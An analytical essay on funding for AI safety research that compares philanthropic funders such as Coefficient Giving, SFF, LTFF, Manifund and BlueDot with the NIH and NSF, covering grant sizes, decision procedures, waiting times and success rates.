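Funding grew unevenly after that. In 2017 Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund became a major funder for a few months, until FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange it depended on, collapsed. The steepest growth is recent. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

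The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the best public record of its growth. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists about $2 million in grants for its first round in 2019, $5.4 million for 2020, $19.4 million for 2021 and slightly less for 2022. For the next two years, the announcements and SFF's homepage disagree. The 2023 announcements add up to $42.3 million, but the homepage gives $33 million. The difference is close to the $9.6 million organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which SFF included in its announcement at Jaan Tallinn's request. For 2024, the announcements add up to about $24 million and the homepage gives $41 million. Some of the extra money may have come from a committee that SFF set up that year to make grants without applications. Both 2024 figures are more than ten times the 2019 total.

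### Compared with public science and AI companies

AI safety philanthropy is still small beside the budgets of the big American science agencies. The NIH received $48.5 billion in fiscal year 2025 and awarded $35.3 billion of it in 55,394 grants, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers*. The NSF's 2025 appropriation was $8.83 billion, according to its *FY 2027 Budget Request*, and supported work at 1,621 colleges, universities and other institutions. The $566 million for AI safety was 1.2% of the NIH's budget and 6.4% of the NSF's.

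The $1.85 billion expected for AI safety philanthropy in 2026 would equal 21% of the 2025 budget of the NSF, which supports most of the sciences. That is a large amount for one subject, but it also pays for policy work, journalism, training courses and conferences, and a large grant may cover several years. The amount available for research in any one year is therefore well below $1.85 billion.

Money per researcher would be a more useful comparison, but the figures aren't detailed enough to calculate it reliably. The NIH and NSF figures count awards and institutions, not people. A single grant can pay a professor, two students and a technician, while the professor also draws salary from three other grants. In AI safety, it is also unclear whom to count, because many researchers work at AI companies and don't use philanthropic money.

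Average grant sizes at least show what a successful applicant can expect.

| Source of grant | Average size | Number of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $1.8M | 232 |
| NIH research project grants, 2025 fiscal year | $675,000 | about 39,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $390,000 | 88 |
| BlueDot career transition grants, to 1 November 2026 | $59,000 | 95 |
| LTFF, 2025 | $58,000 | 20 |
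| Manifund, 2025 | $41,000 | 144 projects |
| BlueDot rapid grants, to 1 November 2026 | $3,000 | 1,181 |

An average NIH research project grant is more than eleven times the size of an average LTFF grant, but this overstates the difference for the researcher. The NIH figure includes overhead, and at the NIH-wide average of 28%, about $486,000 would be left for the research itself. That money often supports a whole laboratory, while the LTFF's $58,000 was typically for one person or a very small project. The NIH also thinks its 2025 average probably rose partly because it paid more grants for several years up front. Still, the $566 million given to AI safety in 2025 would have paid for about 840 average NIH project grants, compared with the roughly 39,000 the NIH supported.

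AI companies probably spend a lot on safety internally, but they don't normally publish the figure. It would also be hard to calculate, because some safety work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, also makes the product easier to sell. In the best-known public commitment, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It disbanded the team in 2024, so the promise is a poor guide to what the company spent.

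Suppose a company employs 100 safety researchers at $1 million each per year, including their computing. It would spend $100 million a year, more than any philanthropic funder except Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. The headcount and cost per researcher are invented, but at that scale a few companies could easily spend as much on safety as all the philanthropists combined.

### The forecast of much more money

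Many people in the field expect far more philanthropy soon. The writer Nan Ransohoff estimates that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended philanthropic spending across all causes, and expects much of the early spending to go towards making the transition to advanced AI go well. EA Funds cites this forecast as a reason for starting the Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient Giving is also planning for a large influx of new money, though it says it doesn't know how much to expect or when.

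The forecast depends on OpenAI and Anthropic going public, which would let their owners sell their shares for cash. The main donors would be the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* notes that $100 billion would be about one-sixth of annual philanthropic spending in the United States. The post calls the whole forecast speculative. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth but may not keep the pledge. Donors may also put money into donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but let them wait years before making grants.

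A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thinks Ransohoff's forecast could be far too high or far too low. It could be too high because, even during earlier public campaigns to encourage giving, the wealthy tended to give away about 1% to 1.5% of their assets a year, whereas the forecast assumes about 10%. At those lower rates, the forecast would fall to roughly $4 billion to $15 billion a year.

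AI safety would get only part of this. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series from the Center for Global Development, a think tank on global poverty, already proposes other uses, such as developing and distributing vaccines. If a tenth of the scaled-down amount went to AI safety, the field would gain $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and the top of that range would nearly double its 2026 funding. A tenth of Ransohoff's original forecast would be $3.7 billion to $10 billion, or two to five times the field's 2026 total. Even the scaled-down gain would be large for a field that got about $566 million in 2025.

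EA Funds argues that organisations are now scarcer than money. Large sums can only go to groups that can hire people and run projects, and the field has many programmes for training individuals but few for starting organisations. EA Funds also says that pilot projects often depend on a first grant of $25,000, but many institutional funders don't make grants that small.

Others think the field lacks people to give the money away. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and says that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter objected that five existing organisations could each use another $10 million, and that SFF funds such groups using part-time evaluators who investigate for a month or two.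 The post's author replied that some of those groups might not meet Coefficient Giving's standard for extra money, while others might be waiting for staff to investigate them.

In EA Funds' closing announcement, a former LTFF manager doubts that evaluators' hours are the main constraint, and puts more weight on the field's ability to notice important ideas that others have overlooked and act on them quickly. These accounts are partly compatible, since a funder with too few staff will prefer one $10 million grant to an organisation over 200 grants of $50,000. All the accounts come from people who run funds, and two come from documents asking for donations or job applications, so some exaggeration is likely.

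The claim that money is no longer scarce fits large organisations much better than it fits individuals. *We're building grantmaking.ai* expects billions of dollars to enter the field but says there is too little capacity to distribute it, especially in smaller grants. In grantmaking.ai's own $1 million round in 2026, reviewers endorsed 91 projects, of which 33 received funding. Some of the other 58 may have been weaker or found funding elsewhere, but there doesn't seem to be a shortage of small projects worth funding. The Transformative AI Fund, which plans to serve this part of the field, started with about $1 million and says it could use several times more.

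## How grant decisions are made

Some funders of small AI safety projects let one trusted person choose which to fund, others combine a dozen people's rankings in software, and public science agencies mostly use panels of experts. These procedures differ in how much they require of applicants, how long they take, and whether a project needs broad support or just one enthusiast.

### Part-time managers at the LTFF

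Most of the LTFF's managers had other jobs. EA Funds explains that the fund deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research and policy work. The manager who wrote the closing announcement thinks that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with the work and rarely develop deep knowledge of any area, which makes it hard for them to back a promising idea that other people dismiss. The manager concedes that full-time grantmakers are better at handling large numbers of small grants.

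Each application went to one manager, who investigated it and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. For years the threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5, and the fund later raised it to 2.9. An application with scores of 4, 2 and 2, for example, would average 2.67, which is enough to pass at 2.5 but not at 2.9.

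The Long-Term Future Fund also published disguised versions of nine applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. One applicant asked for $60,000 for six months of independent research on how a language model's understanding of time might help it deceive people. Another, who had a full-time industry job, asked for $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable Python programs. A third asked for $175,000 towards three years of a PhD on how predictable AI systems are. A community group in Southeast Asia with more than 250 members asked for $50,000.

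None of the borderline projects the fund listed looks like an obviously bad use of money, and most of the applicants had publications or a record of building something. The fund didn't reveal which projects it had accepted, and a commenter complained about this. An applicant could learn from the list roughly how good a borderline project was, but not what would get it accepted.

### How the S-process works

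The S-process, short for "simulation process", replaces a committee vote with a calculation. Each evaluator estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each project, given the funding it already has. For example, the first $80,000 might pay for a researcher, and the next $80,000 for an assistant who adds less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes software that cycles through the evaluators, each time giving some of that evaluator's money to the project where they think the next dollar would do the most good. Funders make similar estimates about the evaluators. Everyone can see the simulated results, argue about them and revise their estimates until the last meeting.

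According to Lightcone Commons, funders and evaluators in its version of the process each write down the order in which they would spend their money. When two of them want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one wants to give more than the other, that person pays the extra amount alone.

Suppose Frida has $200,000 to give and Felix has $100,000. Frida wants an evaluator called Ana to direct her first $100,000 and another called Ben to direct the rest. Felix trusts only Ben. Ana therefore directs $100,000 of Frida's money, and Ben directs $200,000.

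Three projects have applied: an interpretability study, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and a training course. Ana would fund the study until it has $90,000 and give everything else to the course. Ben would fund the study until it has $60,000 and give everything else to the benchmark. They agree on the study's first $60,000, so they share it, with Ana paying $20,000 and Ben paying $40,000. Ana pays the next $30,000 alone. She then has $50,000 left for the course, and Ben has $160,000 left for the benchmark.

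| Project | From Ana's budget | From Ben's budget | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study | $50,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Benchmark | $0 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Training course | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

If Ana and Ben had ignored each other's plans, the study would have received $150,000, which is more than either thought it should get, and the course would have received only $10,000. For donors, one of the main attractions of the S-process is that it avoids this kind of overlap.

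Now suppose Felix loses confidence in Ben and drops out. Ana and Ben each direct $100,000, so they split the study's first $60,000 equally. The study still gets $90,000 and the course gets $40,000, but the benchmark's funding falls from $160,000 to $70,000, even though neither evaluator has changed their opinion of it. An applicant has almost no way to predict this, since funders can adjust their budgets until the end of the round.

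One keen evaluator is enough to secure a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which designed its process so that the results would not represent the evaluators' average opinion. In 2025, SFF had three groups of evaluators, called the Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. It reports that the Freedom evaluators recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research group, while the Main evaluators recommended $12,000 and the Fairness evaluators recommended nothing. To give some weight to broad support, SFF added a simulated evaluator that used the average of everybody's estimates, but it accounted for only about 10% of the money.

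### Speculation Grants

A full Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes six to eight months, so SFF also makes faster awards called Speculation Grants. SFF's regranters, the Speculators, can each approve these grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. According to SFF, most recipients get the money within a month of approval. Individuals need an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply.

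A Speculation Grant is also the normal way into the main round. An evaluator can add an application without one, but in past rounds over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered (not of all applications submitted) had received one. SFF normally deducts the Speculation Grant from the final award, so a project with a $50,000 Speculation Grant and a $200,000 recommendation would receive another $150,000. If the Speculation Grant is larger than the recommendation, the project keeps the difference.

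Lightcone Commons has dropped this filter. It also lets funders give chosen people a budget for making immediate grants. If a project funded this way does well enough in the next round, the grant is paid back to the budget from that round. People can therefore keep making grants if their early choices do well, but otherwise their budget runs out.

### What went wrong in SFF's 2026 round

Evaluators in SFF's 2026 round had about 200 proposals to consider, up from about 120 in 2025. One evaluator wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF had estimated 30 hours of work, but the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and rate each from 0 to 4, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. The applications were so long that the evaluator thinks they read none in full, and the software sometimes deleted their notes.

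Some evaluators also seem to have misunderstood the numbers they were entering. One gave estimates implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed some of them after the post's author objected. An evaluator from the round, who thought they might be the person described, said the figures made more sense in context but endorsed the criticism overall.

SFF's administrators replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide the closer investigations among themselves. They had found four cases of lost or shortened notes in the software's edit history and offered to restore the notes. They also defended the long application, arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort submissions. A commenter used to NIH applications, which can exceed 100 pages, had found SFF's much easier.

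*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a third evaluator's account. Mowshowitz had taken part in SFF four times and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt short of time. He thought the specific criticisms were valid and the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, though his overall view of SFF remained positive.

The amounts involved make the workload more worrying. Leaving aside the simulated average, SFF's 12 evaluators directed $52.7 million of the round's recommendations, an average of about $4.4 million each, or nearly $150,000 for every hour SFF had asked them to spend. The organisers had expected the Freedom evaluators to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the final figure was $31.2 million.

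Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process, may refuse to arrange a grant that evaluators have recommended. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says this is most likely when the company thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. The company asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 contested proposals. Its earlier messages had wrongly said the panel could approve or veto grants, but the panel's advice was not binding.

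In an update of 9 September quoted by Manifund, the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", a backlash from some evaluators and delays in grant decisions. The process also prevented some applications that evaluators had recommended from going ahead. The company's refusals depart further from the S-process than the software problems do, because the calculation is meant to let one evaluator's enthusiasm be enough for a grant. Lightcone Commons does not let funders or evaluators block each other's grants, though it can decline to handle a payment itself.

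### Regranting and the Timaeus case

A Manifund regrantor can approve a grant without persuading anyone else. Regrantors can choose from the proposals on Manifund's website, or find a project themselves and suggest that the people running it apply. Manifund handles the payment. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million.

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Each regrantor knows some people and subjects that a foundation's staff don't, and is likely to start with the best opportunities they have noticed. Giving 20 people a budget is also easier than hiring and training 20 staff.

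Its best example is Timaeus, a research organisation that got its first funding, $143,000, from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, to which Coefficient Giving later awarded $160 million. Manifund estimates that if the early grant had been an investment in a company, it would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

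The calculation is weak evidence about regranting in general. It measures how much a later funder gave, which is only loosely related to how useful the research was, and it doesn't show what would have happened without the $143,000. The regrantors deserve credit for funding Timaeus first, but SFF recommended $426,000 for it in its round for the second half of 2023, so the project might have started anyway, somewhat later or with fewer people.

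Manifund also chose the example because it went well. The successes it describes received about $740,000, or 14% of the regranting money. This includes $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and had already raised $2 million elsewhere. Manifund says that it is presenting a few hits, and it publishes all its grants, so an outsider could check the rest. A fair test would compare a random sample of all its grants with similar applications that were turned down.

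### Fast grants at BlueDot

BlueDot's rapid grants are based on the idea that a small mistake costs less than a long investigation. Suppose checking an application takes ten hours at $75 an hour. The $750 cost is a quarter of a $3,000 grant but only 0.025% of a $3 million one. A funder of very small projects can therefore justify asking only a few questions, paying quickly and accepting that some of the money will achieve nothing.

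The application for a BlueDot rapid grant takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. With a total staff of about 20, it has awarded more than 25 rapid grants a week in 2026. Career transition grants take longer to apply for and to decide.

BlueDot can also watch people work before it decides. It pays for founders to come to San Francisco for five days to develop and pitch a project, and offers up to $200,000 if it likes the result. BlueDot probably learns more this way than from a written proposal, but the format only suits people who can travel and take a week off.

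### Public applications at grantmaking.ai

In its 2026 round, grantmaking.ai made most of each application public. Applicants could keep sensitive details private, and anyone could join the site to comment on or endorse a project. Three reviewers, all with experience in the field or as donors, made the decisions. They aimed to finish by 28 July, 15 days after the priority deadline. The organisers also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

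Public applications let other donors find projects that the round's funders rejected, and let people who know an applicant correct mistaken claims. But a researcher may not want to publish a half-formed idea or tell a future employer that they need money. Commenters may also hesitate to criticise someone they expect to meet at the next conference, especially in a field this small.

The site drew 581 applications for $1 million in funding, and reviewers initially screened out 143. Somebody still has to read many proposals when they are on a public page, but other funders can reuse the work. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the LTFF, so those applicants could enter its first round without starting again.

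### Two-stage calls

For the Alignment Project, AISI reviewed short initial proposals, drew up a shortlist and asked only those teams for more detail. AI Forge similarly asks for an abstract first. The call for proposals in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is about what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. Its initial application should take under an hour, and Astralis aims to reply in four weeks and make a final decision within eight.

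A two-stage application can save applicants a lot of work. If 500 teams each spent ten days on a full proposal, they would use 5,000 working days. If they each spent one day on a first stage and only 100 went on to write full proposals, the total would be 1,500. But reviewers then reject most projects from very little information, which favours people who write well or have a familiar name. The second stage also adds weeks to the decision, and the wait is usually harder for a researcher living on savings than for an institution.

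### Peer review at the NIH and NSF

At the NIH, an official assigns each application to at least three scientists from outside the agency. Under rules that took effect in 2025, these reviewers score the importance of the research and its rigour and feasibility, and judge whether the team has the necessary expertise and resources. They also give an overall score from 1 (best) to 9. A panel of perhaps 20 or more reviewers then meets, usually to discuss only the better-scoring half of the applications. Every eligible member scores each discussed application, and the NIH averages these scores and multiplies the result by ten. An advisory council then reviews the applications again, and the director of the relevant institute makes the final decision.

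The NSF asks reviewers to judge a proposal's intellectual merit and its broader benefits to society. It has traditionally sought at least three outside opinions, by post or through a panel. A programme officer then makes a recommendation, taking into account the balance of subjects and the money available, and a more senior official approves it. The officer doesn't have to follow the reviewers' ranking, so one person's judgement can decide a close case even in formal peer review.

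### How long applicants wait

BlueDot is the only AI safety funder here that publishes measured average decision times, while most others give a target. The table combines these averages and targets with the actual dates of SFF's 2026 round and the NIH's published calendar.

| Funder or programme | Application | Time to decision | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | About 15 minutes | 5 days | Measured average |
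| BlueDot career transition grants | 45 minutes | 12 days | Measured average |
| BlueDot seed grants | About 45 minutes | About 4 weeks | Stated time |
| Falcon Fund, run by a Manifund regrantor | Public proposal | About 1 week | Target |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 1–3 pages and a CV | First response within 21 days | Target |
| Transformative AI Fund | Online form | 6–8 weeks | Target |
| Astralis Foundation's call | Under an hour at first | Within 8 weeks | Target |
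| Lightcone Commons, first round | Four required sections | About 2 months after deadline | Target |
| Coefficient Giving, two open calls | Not stated | Within 3 months | Target |
| SFF 2026 Main Round | Long form | 161 days from deadline to announcement | Actual dates |
| NSF standard grant | Usually up to 15 pages, plus budget and other documents | Within 6 months | Target |
| NIH standard research grant | 12-page research plan, plus many other documents | About 7–10 months from deadline to earliest start | Published calendar |

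Funders often miss their target dates. The Transformative AI Fund says on its form that responses are taking longer than usual. Schmidt Sciences announced no winners in summer 2026, when decisions on two of its calls were due, though it may have told applicants privately. Lightcone Commons planned to announce its recommendations around 23 October but did not release its report on the round until November.

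AI safety funders have long advertised fast decisions. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants, a forerunner of Lightcone Commons, aimed to answer applicants in under 60 days and offered a 14-day option. Lightcone Commons hopes to move to monthly rounds, which would cut the average wait to two or three weeks. For now, an AI safety researcher who asks for $5,000 can expect an answer within days, but one who asks for $300,000 may wait nearly as long as an academic applicant.

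Academics usually spend far more time on applications. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) surveyed applicants to Australia's main medical research funder and found that a new proposal took an average of 38 working days. If one application in five succeeds, that is 190 working days for every grant awarded. The study did not find that spending more time improved an applicant's chances.

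### How well reviewers agree

Experts often disagree about the same application. In *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers assess 150 proposals that the NSF had already considered. They concluded that the outcome depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on chance, including which reviewers read the proposal.

Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They recreated NIH panels with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. However, all 25 applications were good enough that the NIH had eventually funded them. The reviewers would probably have agreed more if some had been bad.

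Review scores do contain some information. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) studied more than 130,000 funded NIH grants. A score one standard deviation worse, a typical amount of variation, was associated with about 15% fewer citations, even after adjusting for the applicant's record. Citations are an imperfect measure of good science, and the study couldn't show what rejected applicants would have done with funding. I think these studies together suggest that panels can recognise weak proposals but are much less reliable at ranking strong ones.

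Some science funders use partial lotteries. Reviewers remove the weak proposals, and the funder draws lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for a small programme that supports unusual ideas. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels cannot separate proposals close to the funding line, and the British Academy has tried the method for small humanities and social science grants. A lottery is quick and prevents favouritism among the finalists, but it makes no use of what the reviewers know about which finalist is best.

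None of the AI safety funders described here appears to use a lottery, though some face conditions that would suit one. The reviewers at grantmaking.ai, for instance, endorsed nearly three times as many projects as the round could fund. The strongest objection to lotteries comes from people who expect a few exceptional projects to produce most of the value. If a regrantor can spot another organization like Timaeus, a lottery would waste that ability, but it would have done about as well with less effort if the choice of Timaeus was mostly luck. Nobody has published the data needed to tell whether such choices reflect skill or luck.

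### Judgement without written criteria

Some applicants complain that AI safety funders base decisions on impressions. Funders may tell applicants that a project fell below a high bar without explaining what the bar was or how the project compared with it. Coefficient Giving publishes considerations for some of its calls for proposals, such as an applicant's track record and the cost-effectiveness of the budget, but weighs them as a whole. The LTFF gave each application a numerical score, but its managers had no shared criteria for awarding points.

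Critics contrast this with the scoring sheets that many governments and traditional foundations use. An American county that funds housing for homeless people might award up to eight points for providing as many flats as promised and up to three for enrolling residents in health insurance. Applicants know what the funder wants, and a grantmaker who favours a friend has to record a false score. The critics would still let grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why.

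Defenders of informal judgement reply that nobody knows what to count. A housing charity can count occupied flats, but a theoretical alignment project may produce no visible results for two years, and its best result may be finding that an idea doesn't work. If a funder rewarded papers or meetings with politicians, applicants would write more papers and hold more meetings, whether or not these helped. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also wanted managers with different principles, because a single set of criteria could exclude the same unusual idea every time.

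NIH reviewers have written criteria and numerical scores and still disagree, which weakens part of the critics' case. Even so, written criteria would tell applicants what to include and make it easier to notice if a funder consistently undervalued one kind of work. A one-page list would add very little time to a five-month round distributing $63 million, though it would be excessive for a $3,000 grant that takes 15 minutes to request.

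Feedback may matter more to independent researchers than the scoring method. NIH and NSF applicants normally receive the reviewers' written comments, which they can use to revise and resubmit a proposal. SFF passes on anonymous comments from its evaluators. The LTFF often sent a standard rejection because it had too many applications to explain each decision. Researchers with no department or manager to ask then had to guess whether the problem was the idea, the budget or the description.

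## How often applications succeed

Recent open calls for AI safety projects funded about 5% to 11% of applications. In the 2025 fiscal year, the NIH funded 13% and the NSF 19%. Many applications to the AI safety calls were weak or off-topic, though, so a serious applicant's chances were considerably better than the calls' overall rates suggest.

### Open calls in AI safety

The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in early 2026. AISI eliminated about seven in eight applications in the first stage, leaving a shortlist of 101, and funded 60, a success rate of just under 7.5%. Shortlisted applicants got help from AISI staff with their plans and budgets, and 59% received a grant. In the same announcement, AISI said it planned a second round for summer 2026,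 although it had earlier told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

The July 2026 round at grantmaking.ai funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%. Reviewers initially screened out 143, and excluding those raises the rate to 7.5%. Of the 91 applications that reviewers endorsed, 36% received funding. For a newcomer deciding whether to apply, 5.7% is the better starting estimate, because they can't know in advance whether a reviewer will endorse them.

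The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, by its only manager, Max Harms, the fund received over 100 applications for its first round in August 2026 and funded eight, or less than 8%. Applicants asked for about $2.5 million in total and received $132,000, or about 5%. The awards ranged from $1,500, for a doctor's pilot study, to $35,000. One award of $20,000 went to an independent researcher who Harms hoped would get more substantial support from a bigger funder. That application counts as successful, but the award would cover only three months at $80,000 a year.

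The AI Safety Fund, which the leading AI companies set up with philanthropists in 2023, had a slightly higher success rate. It chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals, or at most 11%, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its grants were much larger, averaging more than $450,000. They may also be among its last, because Manifund reports that the fund appears to be winding down.

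The LTFF used to accept a larger share of applications. It approved 159 of 825, or 19.3%, between May 2023 and March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). The rate is 23.7% if we exclude the 153 applications it rejected without a full evaluation, and 17.1% if we count only the 141 grants it paid out in that period. The fund has since closed, so these figures are a poor guide to an applicant's chances now.

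Calculating a success rate requires the number of applications as well as the number of awards. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, and Schmidt Sciences selected 27 AI safety projects in February 2025, but neither figure includes the applications that were turned down. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, so a single success rate would be misleading even with both numbers.

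Success rates are also low outside AI safety. ACX Grants, a small-grants programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, funds projects in many areas, including asteroid detection, organ donation and AI. It funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6.4%, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Alexander says he turned down some good ideas because they needed a deeper evaluation than his team could manage, involved conflicts of interest or didn't fit the programme's approach, and others because there wasn't enough money. A rate of around 6% may simply result from a small team inviting anyone to apply for a fixed pot of money.

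### Public science and the humanities

The NSF made 8,377 awards from 43,532 proposals (19%) in the 2025 fiscal year. The NIH made 8,161 new or renewed research project grants from 62,592 applications (13%). In Europe, the ERC gave its 2025 Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, to 478 of 3,928 applicants (12%). UKRI's success rates vary a lot between research councils and schemes, but have mostly been between 15% and 30% in recent years.

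Humanities fellowships can be as competitive as the AI safety calls. The Guggenheim Foundation, which also supports artists and scientists, chose 198 fellows from nearly 3,500 applicants in 2025.

| Programme | Period | Awards | Applications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai | July 2026 | 33 | 581 | 5.7% |
| Guggenheim fellowships | 2025 | 198 | nearly 3,500 | about 6% |
| ACX Grants | 2025 | 42 | 654 | 6.4% |
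| Alignment Project | First round, 2025–26 | 60 | over 800 | under 7.5% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | August 2026 | 8 | over 100 | under 8% |
| AI Safety Fund | Latest group of grants | 11 | over 100 | under 11% |
| ERC Starting Grants | 2025 | 478 | 3,928 | 12.2% |
| NIH research project grants | 2025 fiscal year | 8,161 | 62,592 | 13.0% |
| NSF | 2025 fiscal year | 8,377 | 43,532 | 19.2% |
| LTFF | May 2023–March 2024 | 159 | 825 | 19.3% |

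### Why the NIH's rate fell

The NIH's 13% success rate for research project grants in 2025 was unusually low, down from 21.3% in 2023 and 18.5% in 2024. Between 2024 and 2025, applications rose by 13%, while new and renewed awards fell by about 20%, from 10,265 to 8,161. The success rate would have dropped to 14.7% even if the number of applications had stayed the same, so the drop in awards explains most of the fall.

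The NIH made fewer awards in 2025 even though it spent $26.5 billion on these grants, 3% more than the year before. It says this was probably partly because it paid more of the new grants for several years up front.

The NIH normally pays a grant one year at a time. Suppose an agency has $160 million a year and gives four-year grants worth $500,000 a year. Paying annually, it can support 320 grants at once, with 80 new ones starting each year. If it switches to paying the full $2 million for each new grant upfront, it still owes $120 million to older grants in the first year, and the remaining $40 million pays for only 20 new ones. As the older grants end, it can afford 40 new grants in the second year, 60 in the third and 80 in the fourth. With 400 applications a year, the success rate would drop from 20% to 5% and take three years to recover.

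The NIH moved only some of its grants to up-front payment, so the effect was smaller than in the example. The example also suggests that part of the fall in success rates should be temporary, if the NIH doesn't keep increasing the share it pays up front and its budget doesn't shrink. A researcher whose salary depends on grants, and whose grant ran out in 2025, may not be able to wait for that partial recovery.

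Paying some NIH grants up front made it harder to win one in 2025, but the grants paid this way are safer for recipients because a later budget cut can't easily take the money away.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Applying to the NIH takes weeks of work and requires a host institution's approval, which discourages people with little chance of success. An AI safety funder that accepts a short form from anyone gets many more weak applications, which lower its success rate. The application process can greatly affect how many people apply. When the NSF removed the deadlines from several earth science programmes in 2015, proposals fell by more than half, apparently because researchers no longer rushed to submit something.

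Universities also reject proposals before a funder sees them. AI Forge allows one abstract per university, so if ten professors at one university want to apply, nine fail without appearing in the programme's statistics. Independent researchers applying to an open call face no such filter, so the statistics include all their rejections.

AI has made it even easier to produce an application. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms describes many that AI had obviously written, which often listed test counts but offered little insight. He treats this as a warning sign, partly because some applicants seem to have told an AI agent to find money. He regrets that this makes it harder to fund brilliant outsiders who don't know the field well enough to write a convincing application, but sees no way to avoid it. If such applications keep multiplying, published success rates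 will fall even if the chances of people who write their own stay the same.

Harms's ratings show how much weak applications can lower the success rate. He first rated about 75% of the applications as not promising, 15% as promising and 10% as very promising. After comparing his ratings with an AI model's, he changed some, mostly downwards. Roughly 20% still looked promising, or about 19 of the 93 applications he checked this way. Eight grants from 19 promising applications is a success rate of 42%, close to the 36% for endorsed projects at grantmaking.ai.

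Resubmissions also complicate the count. The NIH allows applicants to revise and resubmit a rejected proposal, and it counts both versions as one application if they arrive in the same fiscal year. Someone with a 13% chance on each of three independent attempts would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a revised proposal may be better and a poor one may fail every time. Harms discouraged several early proposals to his fund whose writers came back with much better ideas and won grants.

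Applying to several funders at once can make the success rate look lower than the share of researchers who get funded. If a researcher sends the same proposal to five funders and gets a grant from one, the funders' combined records show five applications and one award, a success rate of 20%, although the researcher got the money. Multiple applications are probably common in AI safety, where funders encourage people to apply widely and Lightcone Commons has imported applications from other funders. Adding up the field's applications would therefore exaggerate how many people are looking for money.

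Short grants also produce more awards per person. The LTFF gave Logan Smith, who worked on interpretability, $40,000 every six months for two years. If each payment followed a new application, Smith accounted for four applications and four successes. A scientist with a single NIH grant would be counted once over the same two years, because the NIH leaves the yearly payments on an existing grant out of its success rate. Frequent renewals could therefore make a fund's success rate higher than a newcomer's chance of getting a grant. They may have raised the LTFF's 19.3%, which also covers a different period and a different group of applicants.

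### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's "over 95%"

SFF says that over 95% of the applications before its evaluators already had a Speculation Grant. These grants are the usual way to reach the evaluators, so the figure doesn't show how many applicants get one.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them get Speculation Grants, and evaluators add ten others to the round. The evaluators then consider 210 applications, 95% of which have a Speculation Grant, even though only 20% of applicants received one. If 400 people had applied instead, 50% would have received one, but the share among applications the evaluators consider would still be 95%.

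In its main round, SFF recommended 115 grants from about 200 proposals in 2026, a success rate of roughly 58%, and 88 grants from about 120 proposals in 2025, or 73%. These rates can help somebody who already has a Speculation Grant judge their chances of more money. For anyone else, the important number is how many people applied to the Speculators.

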